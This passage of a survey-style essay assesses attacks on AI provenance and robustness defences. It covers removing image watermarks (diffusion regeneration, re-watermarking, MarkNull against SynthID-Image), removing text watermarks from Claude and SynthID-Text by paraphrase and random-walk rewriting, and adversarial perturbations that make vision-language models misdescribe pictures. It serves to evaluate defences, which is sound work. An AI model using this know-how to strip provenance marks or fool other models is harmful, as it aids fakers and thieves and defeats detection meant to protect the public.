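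Zhao and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024) that enough noise defeats every possible detector of a faint mark. A broader impossibility theorem assumes that the attacker can judge quality and can make small random changes that often preserve it, but this one gives numbers. In its simplest form, the argument compares a marked picture with its unmarked twin. Let δ be the distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, and let σ be the strength of random noise added to each value. After the noise, a detector has to decide which of two overlapping bell curves a picture came from. If it may wrongly flag a share α of unmarked pictures, it can detect at most

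Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + δ/σ)

of the marked ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 0.1%, the limit is 99.8% when the mark is six times as large as the noise, 46% when it is three times as large, and 1.8% when the two are equal. Nothing that the diffusion model does afterwards can raise the limit, because processing cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed.

The theorem does not show that a mark can be removed with little damage to the picture, because small changes add up over a whole picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so a mark that shifts each of them by one brightness level out of 255 has a length δ of about 887 levels. To match it, the noise on every value would have to be more than three times the full brightness range, and no model could recover the scene from that. Real marks disappear under much weaker noise, partly because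 real detectors fall far short of the ideal one. Attackers also tend to add the noise to a compressed version of the picture, and the compression may already have discarded part of the mark.

How much image quality the attacker gives up has to be measured. *Disentangle and Drop* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on seven watermarks. It reports closeness to the original as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where 30 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the brightness range and 20 dB to 10%. The paper's attack does not need a diffusion model, so it could be tested with and without using one to redraw the picture. Without redrawing, decoders got 37.3% of the hidden bits wrong on average, and the pictures stayed at 26.1 dB. With redrawing, the error rate rose to 48.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and closeness fell to 21.5 dB. The most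 destructive setting raised the error rate to 52.1% and left the pictures at 18 dB, a typical error of about an eighth of the brightness range.

### What attacks did to real marks

Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Vanishing Watermarks*, report that the attacker loses very little image quality. They marked 500 photographs with each of three schemes and regenerated them with about 30% noise. Decoding accuracy fell from almost 100% to 7.4% for StegaStamp, 12.8% for TrustMark and 24.5% for VINE, while image quality remained at 31.8 dB.

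These figures deserve little weight. The paper describes the 7.4% as the share of bits that StegaStamp's decoder got right and calls it chance level, but guessing gets half the bits right. If the decoder got 92.6% of them wrong, anybody could recover most of the message by flipping every bit. Two of the paper's authors also co-wrote *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes its own tables as "hypothetical but realistic". Other groups found that much more of the watermarks survived. In Li and colleagues' tests, a diffusion attack left about 74% of StegaStamp's bits correct, even though it changed the pictures enough to lower their fidelity to 23.4 dB.

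Whether 74% accuracy counts as survival depends on what the defender needs. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the error correction in such schemes typically fails below about 90% accuracy, so the message is lost. But a defender checking only whether a known message is present would see 74 of 100 bits match by chance in fewer than one in a million pictures. Anyone who reports that a mark was "removed" should specify whether the message could no longer be read or a known message could no longer be detected.

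Bulychev and colleagues attacked watermarks by adding a second watermark on top of the first, rather than redrawing the picture with a general image generator. Embedding a mark and removing one both involve finding a small change that alters a detector's answer, so a tool built to embed marks might also remove them. Of the eight schemes they tested, six can mark a finished picture. They applied each of those six on top of all eight, itself included, in two collections of pictures, making 96 combinations. Detection of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal fell to near zero when the same scheme was applied again with a different message. The attack caused less than half the visual damage of the strongest regeneration attacks. RoSteALS and ZoDiac held up better, with detection staying at 50% or higher whichever second mark was added.

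An attacker would need to know which scheme to apply. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the scheme from the picture alone, and it was right 87.8% to 95.3% of the time. The attacker also needs a copy of the encoder, which is easy to get for published schemes. Google keeps the encoder for SynthID-Image private, and that scheme was not among the eight. Re-watermarking may not hide that a picture came from a machine, because the picture still carries a mark, now with the attacker's message, and a detector that looks for any mark of that type may still respond. The attack suits someone who wants to claim another person's work, because the new mark supports the false claim.

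The only direct test of Google's system in this literature is small. In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them in nine ways and asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether it could find the watermark. Eight of the attacks succeeded on all 20 pictures. The eight included plain diffusion regeneration and the team's own method, MarkNull, which uses a public diffusion model to estimate the noise from which a picture could have been generated, then adjusts the picture to weaken its statistical connection with that noise. MarkNull's pictures scored best of the eight on the paper's combined quality measure.

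Twenty successes out of twenty is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Asking a chatbot is also an indirect way to read a detector. But the ninth attack makes it unlikely that Gemini was simply missing watermarks that were still there. That attack passed the pictures through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and Gemini found the watermark in all 20 afterwards. This fits Gowal and colleagues' account, which specifically mentions testing and resisting weak regeneration with autoencoders. Similar compression models did well against older watermarks. In Li and colleagues' tests, one caused errors in 38% of the bits while keeping the pictures at 30.7 dB. SynthID-Image therefore seems harder to remove than those older watermarks, but ordinary diffusion models appear able to remove it.

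The evidence on image quality is weaker than the evidence on removal. At a milder setting that still succeeded every time, MarkNull's pictures were at 25.4 dB, a typical error of about 5%. Cao and colleagues rated them only with automated metrics, so we can't tell from these results how many viewers would notice or mind the difference.

### Marks in the starting noise

Zhao and colleagues' proof depends on the marked picture being close to an unmarked version of it. Some schemes avoid this by adding the mark before the picture is generated. A diffusion model turns each pattern of starting noise into a different picture, so a developer can hide a message in the choice of noise. The detector reads the message by running the process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise. Because the mark influences the layout of the scene, a redrawing that preserves the layout may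 also preserve the mark.

Cao and colleagues compared image watermarking schemes on 100 pictures each. Gaussian Shading and PRC put the watermark in the starting noise from which the picture is generated. RivaGAN adds it to a finished picture, as does VINE, which uses a diffusion model to help.

| Mark | Bits correct after plain diffusion regeneration | Bits correct after MarkNull |
|---|---|---|
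| RivaGAN | 61.8% | 59.8% |
| VINE | 91.7% | 64.9% |
| PRC | 96.8% | 51.2% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.7% | 41.6% |

Plain regeneration barely affected Gaussian Shading and PRC, the two schemes that use the starting noise. This is a real advantage, and it shows that "diffusion removes watermarks" is too broad. MarkNull, which was designed to break the link with the starting noise, left both schemes performing little better than chance, without an obvious loss of image quality. Quality scores after the attack were 4.11 for Gaussian Shading and 3.80 for PRC, against an average of 3.93 over all nine marks in the study. Putting the mark into the content therefore did not tie removal to visible damage, at least by automated measures.

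*CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a secret key to Gaussian Shading. During generation, the key forces the developing picture to satisfy a set of equations, and only someone who has the key can run the process backwards accurately. This is mainly meant to prevent forgery, in which an attacker recovers the starting noise from an innocent user's picture and generates an offensive picture from it. The success rate of forgery fell from 100% to 28.12%, and the detector still recognised every genuine picture. Lai and colleagues also report strong resilience against removal. Because the scheme builds on Gaussian Shading, a defender should test it against MarkNull before relying on that resilience.

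Marking the starting noise has drawbacks for a company with many generators. The mark depends on the model that made the picture, and reading it takes much more computing than reading a mark added to a finished picture. It also cannot protect a photograph taken with a camera. Gowal and colleagues chose to mark finished pictures because one detector can then cover every Google model, present and future.

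In April 2026, Google denied that a publicly available tool could systematically remove SynthID. That does not rule out a tool that works on only some pictures. Such a tool would be a poor way to remove the marks from a million pictures, but one success may be enough for someone with a single fake and a way to check the result. Google can retrain the decoder at any time to respond to a known attack, but this can help only if the noise has left traces of the mark in the attacked pictures. Google also cannot change the marks on pictures already in circulation.

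### The faker and the thief

Li and colleagues argue that strong diffusion should count as redrawing a picture rather than removing its watermark. They count an attack as successful only if the detector fails and the picture stays close to the original. A heavily regenerated picture may show the same street in the same light, but the model has replaced details that had nothing to do with the watermark. This definition favours their attack, which separates a picture into its visible structure and a remainder that holds most of the watermark, then discards the remainder. At its standard setting, the attack caused errors in 40% of the watermark's bits and kept the pictures at 29 dB.

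Their distinction is correct for some attackers and irrelevant to others. Suppose a faker uses a service that watermarks its output to generate a picture of a riot that never happened, and wants people to believe it is a photograph. If the redrawing moves a window or changes a stranger's face, the picture is as believable as before. It loses value only if the model produces something suspicious, such as garbled lettering on a sign, in which case the faker can try again. For this attacker, the degradation loss L is close to zero even when the distance from the original is large.

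The cost C is also low, since the faster version of MarkNull takes half a second per picture on a single data-centre graphics processor. The deterrence test therefore depends almost entirely on the outside option. Anyone who can run a regeneration attack already has an image generator that adds no watermark, because the attack uses one. If that generator can draw a convincing riot, the faker has no reason to attack the marked picture, and the defence passes the deterrence test without contributing anything. If the marked service is clearly better, for instance at following a complicated description, the attack is worthwhile, because the redrawn picture keeps the better composition, although its fine detail may drop to the weaker model's standard. Either way, the faker gets a believable picture with no mark, so the defence fails the sufficiency test.

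Suppose a thief takes a marked photograph from an agency's website to sell. The buyer wants that photograph, of that minister at that meeting, so a redrawing that gives the minister a slightly different face is worthless. If the photograph is worth 100 to the thief, a free picture of the same minister is worth 60, and the attack costs almost nothing, then deterrence requires the attack to destroy at least 40% of the photograph's value. Heavy regeneration may well do that much damage, so a defender who tested only heavy regeneration would report a pass.

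But the thief will choose the least damaging attack. Re-watermarking removes several published marks with much less visual damage, and Li and colleagues' method keeps the picture at 29 dB. Neither group measured what a buyer would pay for the result, but a loss of 40% seems unlikely when the faces and objects are intact. The defence therefore probably fails the deterrence test for these marks. Whether it passes the sufficiency test depends on how the picture will be used. Small errors are invisible in a news site's thumbnail, but an art publisher or a court examining the photograph as evidence might reject the same file.

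The damage can be measured to suit each attacker. For the faker, raters should see the attacked picture alone and say whether they believe it. For the thief, raters should see it beside the original and say whether they would accept it as the same photograph. Gowal and colleagues used both arrangements to check that their mark was invisible, with team members comparing pictures side by side and outside raters judging single pictures. Using both arrangements on attacked pictures would give a separate L for each attacker, which a figure in decibels cannot do.

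Because the thief needs a faithful copy, the defender can also trace it without a hidden signal. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact numerical description of each generated picture and searching for close matches later. An agency could do this with its photographs, since a copy close enough to sell is likely to be close enough to match. However, false matches become more common as the collection grows, and the owner has to pay for storage or delete old entries. A redrawn fake may match too, but only if the company that generated the original kept a record of it.

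## Judging text watermarks

A picture can hold a faint signal because nobody notices a pixel that is slightly too bright. Readers see every letter of a text, so a designer has to hide a watermark in the choice of words.

### A mark made of word choices

A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark on, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. It still looks random to a reader, and over many sentences neither word appears more often than it would without the watermark. Someone with the key can check whether the words in a passage match the choices it would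 have produced.

The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tournament in which the key scores each candidate word, the candidates compete in pairs, and the model writes the winner. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them over the text. When Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, marked the answers to 100 writing prompts this way, the average score was 0.563, compared with 0.501 without the mark. The standard deviation for unmarked texts was 0.009, so the gap was about seven standard deviations.

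The gap is much harder to see in a short text. If the scores of different words are independent, the score of a passage a tenth as long varies about three times as much, so the same gap is only 2.2 standard deviations. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages would then miss more than half of the marked ones.

Factual and exact text poses a different problem, because the model has few words to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so every candidate in the tournament is the same word. Most computer code also leaves little choice, and when a model proofreads a text, it chooses only a few corrections. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) reports that detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate on the fifth of prompts that left the model least freedom than on the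 fifth that left it most. A designer could force the mark into such passages, but *CORE-BREW* (2026) warns that this may harm fluency, style or factual accuracy.

The claim that removing a watermark degrades the text has the same weakness as the equivalent claim about invisible marks on pictures. Attackers damage the text only because they do not know where the mark is, so the damage is incidental to removing it. Texts that rewriting is most likely to spoil, such as programs or contract clauses, also contain little of the mark.

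Anthropic says that light editing of its marked text "probably won't remove the watermark completely", but that a complete rewrite that replaces every word will. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the mark may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation. Anthropic does not claim that removing the mark spoils the text. It says it is arguable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated, which is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but much less so if another model did.

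### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold. A watermark is strong in this sense if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without a significant loss of quality. The proof covers any mark that depends on a randomly chosen key, in text or in pictures, whereas the proof about added noise in the previous section covered only faint marks on pictures.

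The attacker wants text that is as good as the original, even if it says something different. A student with a watermarked essay, for example, would accept any essay that would get the same grade. The argument therefore assumes that the attacker has a quality judge, a function Q(x, y) that scores text y between 0 and 1 as a response to request x. It also assumes that the attacker has a random rewriter, which makes a small change such as replacing a few words. The rewriter may spoil the text most of the time, as long as at least a fixed share ε of its changes leave the quality no lower than before.

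The texts that the judge rates at least as highly as the marked one form a graph, with a link from one text to another if the rewriter can turn the first into the second in a single step. The attacker starts at the marked text, and the rewriter proposes a change. If the judge rates the result highly enough, the attacker moves to the new text. Otherwise, the attacker asks for another proposal. A move takes at most about 1/ε proposals on average, and the quality never falls below its starting level.

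The walk also has to lose all trace of where it began. It is guaranteed to do so eventually if it can get from any text on the map to any other, and if its returns to a text are not restricted to regular intervals, such as only after an even number of steps. Its probability of being at each text then settles to a fixed value that does not depend on where it started, just as the order of a pack of cards after enough shuffling does not depend on the original order. The number of steps needed to come close to these fixed probabilities is the mixing time.

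At this point the secret key no longer matters. It influenced where the walk began, but neither the judge nor the rewriter uses it, so the map and the long-run probabilities would be the same under any key. If the final text is independent of the key, the detector can flag it only by mistake. With a false positive rate of α, the attacker therefore escapes detection with probability about 1 − α.

The simpler version of the theorem guarantees only half that success rate, (1 − α)/2, because it assumes a connected map only for starting texts of at least median quality. If the false positive rate α is 10%, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. A fuller version extends the assumption to worse starting texts and raises the success rate arbitrarily close to 90%.

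Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging a text is no harder than writing it, so the watermarked model could itself serve as the judge. They defend the second by pointing out that the watermark, like the walk, works only when a request has more than one good answer. They expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

### What the theorem does not show

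The theorem does not establish how long the walk takes on real text. The number of proposals grows with the mixing time, which nobody can calculate for a map of all good essays, and a student could not use an attack that took a trillion steps. The simple proof also assumes a perfect judge. A real judge misses some damage, and the theorem does not show how much will build up.

The theorem gives no guarantee to an attacker who needs a particular text, because the walk preserves the quality of the response rather than its meaning, and the final essay may argue for something else. The theorem also does not cover weak watermarks, which resist only a stated set of edits, or software that recognises machine-written prose by its style rather than by a key.

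Zhang and colleagues attacked three watermarks on news articles that Llama 2 7B, a small open model, had completed. A weaker model, T5, proposed the changes. For KGW, the best-known of the three watermarks, the detector's average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above the level for unmarked text to 1.6. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average scores for the three watermarks were between −0.07 and −0.09.

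The loss in quality therefore looks small, but the measurement would have missed a modest one, because GPT-4's preference for one version scored zero unless it was strong. Removal was also incomplete. For KGW, the average detection score after the attack was only just below the threshold of 1.645, so many individual texts were probably still above it.

### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They had Llama 3.1 70B write 270 texts using three watermarks. At each point in the text, KGW uses the key to choose a set of favoured words and makes them slightly more likely. SIR does something similar based on the meaning of the preceding text, and Adaptive marks only the places where the model has a lot of freedom in choosing the next word. They then ran walks of 100 to 1,000 steps with seven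 rewriters, some of which replaced single words while others paraphrased the whole text.

To test whether the walks had mixed, researchers took two starting texts for the same request, ran a walk from one, and asked a language model which text the result came from. If the walk had mixed fully, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 70B identified the right text in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two other models solved the remaining cases.

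The walks were therefore nowhere near the state that the proof relies on, but the watermark may still have gone. Rewriting every sentence of a story about a lighthouse keeper can remove a mark carried by the sentences and leave the story recognisable. In these experiments, rewriting one sentence at a time removed the SIR mark from 75% of texts, and the texts could still be traced to their originals. An attacker who wants to keep the content would prefer a walk that does not mix.

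Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect every good text to every other without passing through bad ones. A writer turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* this way would have to go through muddled hybrids that a strict judge would reject. Good texts may therefore form separate groups, with no acceptable path between them. This is a serious objection to the proof, but an attacker doesn't need to leave the starting group if it also contains unmarked texts.

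The quality judge was a bigger obstacle. The researchers collected 795 human comparisons of texts before and after editing, and checked automatic judges against them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 falls both when a judge approves damaged texts and when it rejects good ones. Using this judge at every step would have cost too much, so the attacks relied on a cheaper one that scored 69.8%. Such errors add up over a long series of edits. If 1% of the accepted edits do damage that no later edit repairs, 78% of texts will contain some damage after 150 edits.

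On average, the walks removed the mark from 26.1% of texts. Human reviewers judged only about 40% of the successfully attacked texts they read to be at least as good as the originals, which lowers the success rate to 10.5% if an attack must also preserve quality.

The 10.5% is an average over 21 combinations of watermark and rewriter, several of which almost never worked. After human review, the best rewriter succeeded on 49% of texts with the SIR mark, 23% with KGW and 18% with Adaptive, although each figure is based on 20 reviewed texts. The reviewers said only whether a text had become worse, not by how much. A student may be willing to hand in an essay that is slightly worse than the original, so the reviewers' verdicts do not give the degradation loss L.

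Access to the detector would help the attacker. If the attacker could have seen the detector's scores and kept the version with the lowest score, the average removal rate before human review would have been 36.4%. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, which makes this attack harder.

### Which barriers depend on the models

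How weak the judge is depends on the models used. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models might become accurate enough to guide an attack. A better rewriter also helps the attacker, because it makes fewer bad edits for the judge to catch. How slowly the walk mixes depends more on the size of each step, because rewriting a whole paragraph changes more than swapping one word. A model that can reliably rewrite a whole text at once may not need a walk.

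Ng and colleagues attacked SynthID-Text with weak rewriters, namely older translation and paraphrasing models and simple word changes, and reported that 2% to 14% of attacks succeeded. But they counted an attack as successful only if the detector's score fell below 0.5. Unmarked texts average 0.501, so about half of them would count as marked by that standard.

A fairer threshold would be two standard deviations above the unmarked average, or 0.519. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score to 0.510, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of those texts would have passed as unmarked, compared with the reported 11%. But the replacements also raised the average number of grammatical errors per text from about 2 to 24. Translation into another language and back added almost no errors but left average scores of 0.526 to 0.530, still above the threshold. With these tools,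 the attacker had to choose between removing the mark and keeping the quality.

Li and colleagues found that this is no longer so. They tested an open implementation of SynthID-Text on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 passages of web text for each model and attack. They counted a removal as a full success only if the resulting text also scored at least 3 points with Prometheus, an automatic judge. The table shows the range over the three models. The first column of figures is the share of detected marks that the attack removed, and the second is the share of all texts that both lost the mark and scored at least 3.

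| Attack | Marks removed | Removed with quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the whole text | 81–97% | 76–85% |
| A specialised paraphrasing model rewrites the text | 69–85% | 58–70% |
| A model rewrites only the suspicious passages | 74–98% | 40–87% |
| Step-by-step search with a quality check | 82–88% | 42–47% |
| Edits to individual words | 91–100% | 22–38% |

Editing individual words removed the most watermarks but usually ruined the text. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole text removed almost as many and kept most of the quality. On two of the three models, rewriting removed 178 of the 192 detected watermarks, and 170 of the 200 texts also passed the judge. With the passing score raised to 4 points, the success rate on those two models was still 77%. The step-by-step search, which is the attack most like Zhang and colleagues' walk, did much worse, so a defender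 who tests only walks will overstate how much quality attacks destroy.

The judge is the weak point of this test, because no independent human raters checked its verdicts. When Harel-Canada and colleagues tried a judge of the same type, its F1 score was 67.6%. If people had accepted only 40% of the texts that lost their mark, as they did in the 2025 experiments, rewriting the whole text would have succeeded on about 72 of the 200 texts, or 36%. The true rate is probably between 36% and 85%, well above the 10% that made watermarks look safe in 2025.

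Part of the difference may come from the texts and watermarks rather than from progress in rewriting. Li and colleagues' test also shows how a weak detector can make a watermark look robust. On Dolly, another set of prompts, the detector found the mark in just 113 of the 200 texts before the attack. Whole-text rewriting removed 112 of those marks, yet its success rate was only 52%.

Other recent tests gave similar results. *SAMark* (2026) puts SynthID-Text in its lowest robustness band, with fewer than 30% of texts detected after whole paragraphs were paraphrased. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase texts carrying a new watermark, and detection fell to 34.9% for one source model and 57.0% for another. On a similarity scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, the paraphrases scored 0.63 against the originals, while two separate answers to the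 same prompt scored 0.13. The paraphrases therefore kept most of the meaning, which matters to an attacker who wants that particular text.

In *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025), GPT-4o-mini evaded watermark detection 49.6% of the time by plain paraphrasing and 99.5% of the time with a more targeted attack. A language model judged that the targeted attack preserved meaning better than earlier strong attacks, but not as well as plain paraphrasing.

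Using newer models as judges has not settled how much an attack lowers text quality. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (2026) had two recent models compare attacked texts with the originals, showing each pair in both orders. Neither model ever rated the attacked version better in both orders, but the two differed on how often the original was better and how often the versions were equal.

### An attacker who can already write

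In *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) give figures that fit the deterrence test. They attacked several watermarks with a walk of the kind that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Detectors with a 5% false positive rate found 84% to 96% of marked texts before the attack and 24% to 57% afterwards. Scores on a writing benchmark fell from 4.10 to 3.61, a relative loss of 12%, and accuracy on school mathematics from 51.1% to 46.7%, a relative loss of 9%. The whole process took four to ten times as long as generating the marked text.

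Suppose a marked essay would be worth 100 to a student without its mark, the student's own unmarked model can write one worth 70, and the attack costs 1. To deter the student, the attack must reduce the essay's value by at least 29%. If it reduces the value by only 12%, the student still has a good reason to attack. As with the faked riot picture, a student whose own model writes almost as well doesn't need the marked text. The watermark fails the sufficiency test in both cases.

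Researchers on both sides of the argument recognise that it matters whether an attacker could write a fresh answer instead of removing the watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that an attack is therefore meaningful only if the attacker's model is much weaker than the watermarked one. Zhang and colleagues checked this for their own attack by having T5 write 40 articles by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked article every time. In the attack, T5 had therefore preserved a quality it could not have produced alone, with a judge rejecting its bad edits.

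A model that rewrites a whole text well is usually a decent writer. *Look It Up* (2026) observes that a strong rewrite of everything is very close to generating a new text with the same intent. But the rewriting model may still lack the knowledge or judgement that went into the original. In that case the watermarked text is worth attacking, because the attacker keeps its argument and facts and loses only the phrasing.

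The outside option also depends on what other companies do. Wu and colleagues point out that users can easily switch between ten or more capable models, and argue that reliable detection would require the providers to coordinate their watermarks. Even if they did, anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out.

A defender who wants to claim deterrence should have people rate three texts for each request: the watermarked text, the same text after the attack, and a text that the attacker's model wrote without help. The difference between the first two ratings is the quality lost in the attack, and the third rating is the quality the attacker could get without using the watermarked text.

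## Judging defences that force adversarial changes to be visible

A watermark is embedded in the picture or text that the attacker wants to use. A defence against adversarial perturbations is instead built into a model, and the attack risks damaging the picture that the attacker wants to get past that model. The defender hopes to make the model so hard to fool that any change large enough to fool it also spoils the picture.

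### Budgets and robust training

Researchers usually limit the attacker with a *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon). A digital picture stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may not change any of these numbers by more than ε. If δ is the change to the picture, the rule is

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

A budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight brightness levels, or about 3% of the full range. A budget of 1/255 allows a single level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

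In robust training, also called adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. They look for the weights θ that minimise

the average over all training pictures x of max loss(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over every δ within the budget.

Here f is the model with weights θ, y is the correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The maximum represents the most harmful change that the budget allows, and training adjusts the weights until even that change does little harm. A common method searches for that change in ten steps for each picture, so a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

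If robust training worked perfectly, an attacker would have to exceed the budget ε. People might still not notice the larger change, because ε measures change in brightness rather than visibility. The defender therefore has to show both that small changes fail to fool the model and that people either notice the changes that do fool it or see something different in the picture.

### What people saw in the pictures that fooled the best model

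Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this most clearly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Their best model set a record at the time. It correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 test pictures before an attack and 73.71% after AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks) with a budget of 8/255.

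That left 2,629 errors. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified the attacked versions of those pictures and rated their own confidence as high or low. The team counted a picture as still valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 were valid and 727 were not. In about 280 (39%) of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people made the same mistake. The attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of the wrong class. The raters could not reliably identify anything in the remaining invalid pictures.

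So the damage that defenders hope for occurs in only 28% of the pictures that the model got wrong. Some of those errors needed no attack, since the model misclassified about 632 pictures before anyone altered them. Even if every invalid picture came from the other 1,997, the attack would have spoiled only 36% of the pictures on which it caused an error. The rest fooled the best model available, and people could still tell what they showed. The raters said what they saw, not whether the picture looked tampered with, so some of the valid pictures may have been visibly altered.

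The invalid pictures also limit measured robustness. If an attack turns a horse into something that everyone takes for a deer, a classifier that answers "deer" agrees with people, but the benchmark marks it wrong because the label is still "horse". A classifier that judged every picture as people do would therefore score below 100%. Assuming that people would have recognised all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%. They had separately estimated how robustness grows with model size, data and computing, and found that it levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

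The match between the two estimates is suggestive, but the human estimate comes from only three raters, all from the research team. The attack also targeted the model, not the raters, so the 90% figure measures how well people read pictures that weren't made to fool them. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, and the errors the model still makes are real failures to recognise what people recognise.

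Since then, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget has risen by less than two percentage points, to the 75.28% listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Robust training also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the defender loses accuracy even when nobody attacks. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined scored on average 7.6 points lower on unaltered pictures than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a harder collection of larger photographs, the average gap was 8.5 points.

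*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether robust models divide pictures into classes as people do. The experiment used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models disagreed, one labelling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four models used to make the pictures each agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, but their average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models matched each person's choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who may generate a new picture, rather than alter a given one within a budget, can therefore find pictures that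 people classify one way and a robust model classifies another.

### Models that describe what they see

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures, which a vision encoder turns into numbers that the language model uses to answer questions. Such models can recognise far more than a CIFAR-10 classifier, so one might expect an attacker to need a more obvious change to fool them.

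Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, found the opposite for Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model. They altered a picture of one thing, such as a dog, so that the encoder's output resembled its output for a picture of another, such as a cat. An attack counted as a complete replacement only if the model's answers were that the main object was a cat, that there was a cat in the picture and that there was no dog. The table gives the results for 469 pairs of pictures.

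| Budget | Model confirms the false object | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The attack worked on videos with an even smaller budget of 1/255, completely replacing the content of 35.9% of 128 videos. Models had seemed safe at 4/255 or below only because earlier attacks were too weak to achieve much in that range.

These figures apply to an attacker who has the model's weights and can feed the altered file to it directly. The researchers did not test whether the changes survive compression or carry over to other models. They used one language model to score the answers and did not check its scores against human ones. The attack gave similar results on a second Qwen model, but on LLaVA-1.5, an older model, it did not converge within the allowed steps.

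Attackers who lack a closed model's weights can prepare a picture on open models and hope that it also fools the closed one. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on commercial models, using 100 pairs of pictures. An attack counted as a success if the model described the picture the attacker had chosen.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
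|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

In the first column, three of the four models resisted at least 80% of attacks at the smallest budget, which could give a defender some reassurance. But this result is for one attack method, and the same team's previous method succeeded in only 4% to 24% of attacks on these models at that budget. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with pictures that stayed above 30 dB. Changing every value in a picture by eight levels would give about 30 dB.

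Models have therefore not gained this protection by becoming more capable, probably because the attack takes effect before the language model starts reasoning. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models through their vision encoders alone, which made up between 1.6% and 18% of each model. With changes limited to 5% of the brightness range, they made one of the models describe a tank as an ambulance. More reasoning doesn't help much if the encoder's output already represents the tank as an ambulance. In the tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture, sometimes described an area as "glitchy", but the attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

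Robust training has also helped most when applied to the encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model and encoders adversarially trained on huge numbers of captioned web pictures. They attacked these models with a budget of 8/255 and averaged accuracy over four sets of questions about pictures.

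| Version of the model | No attack | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Robust encoder | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
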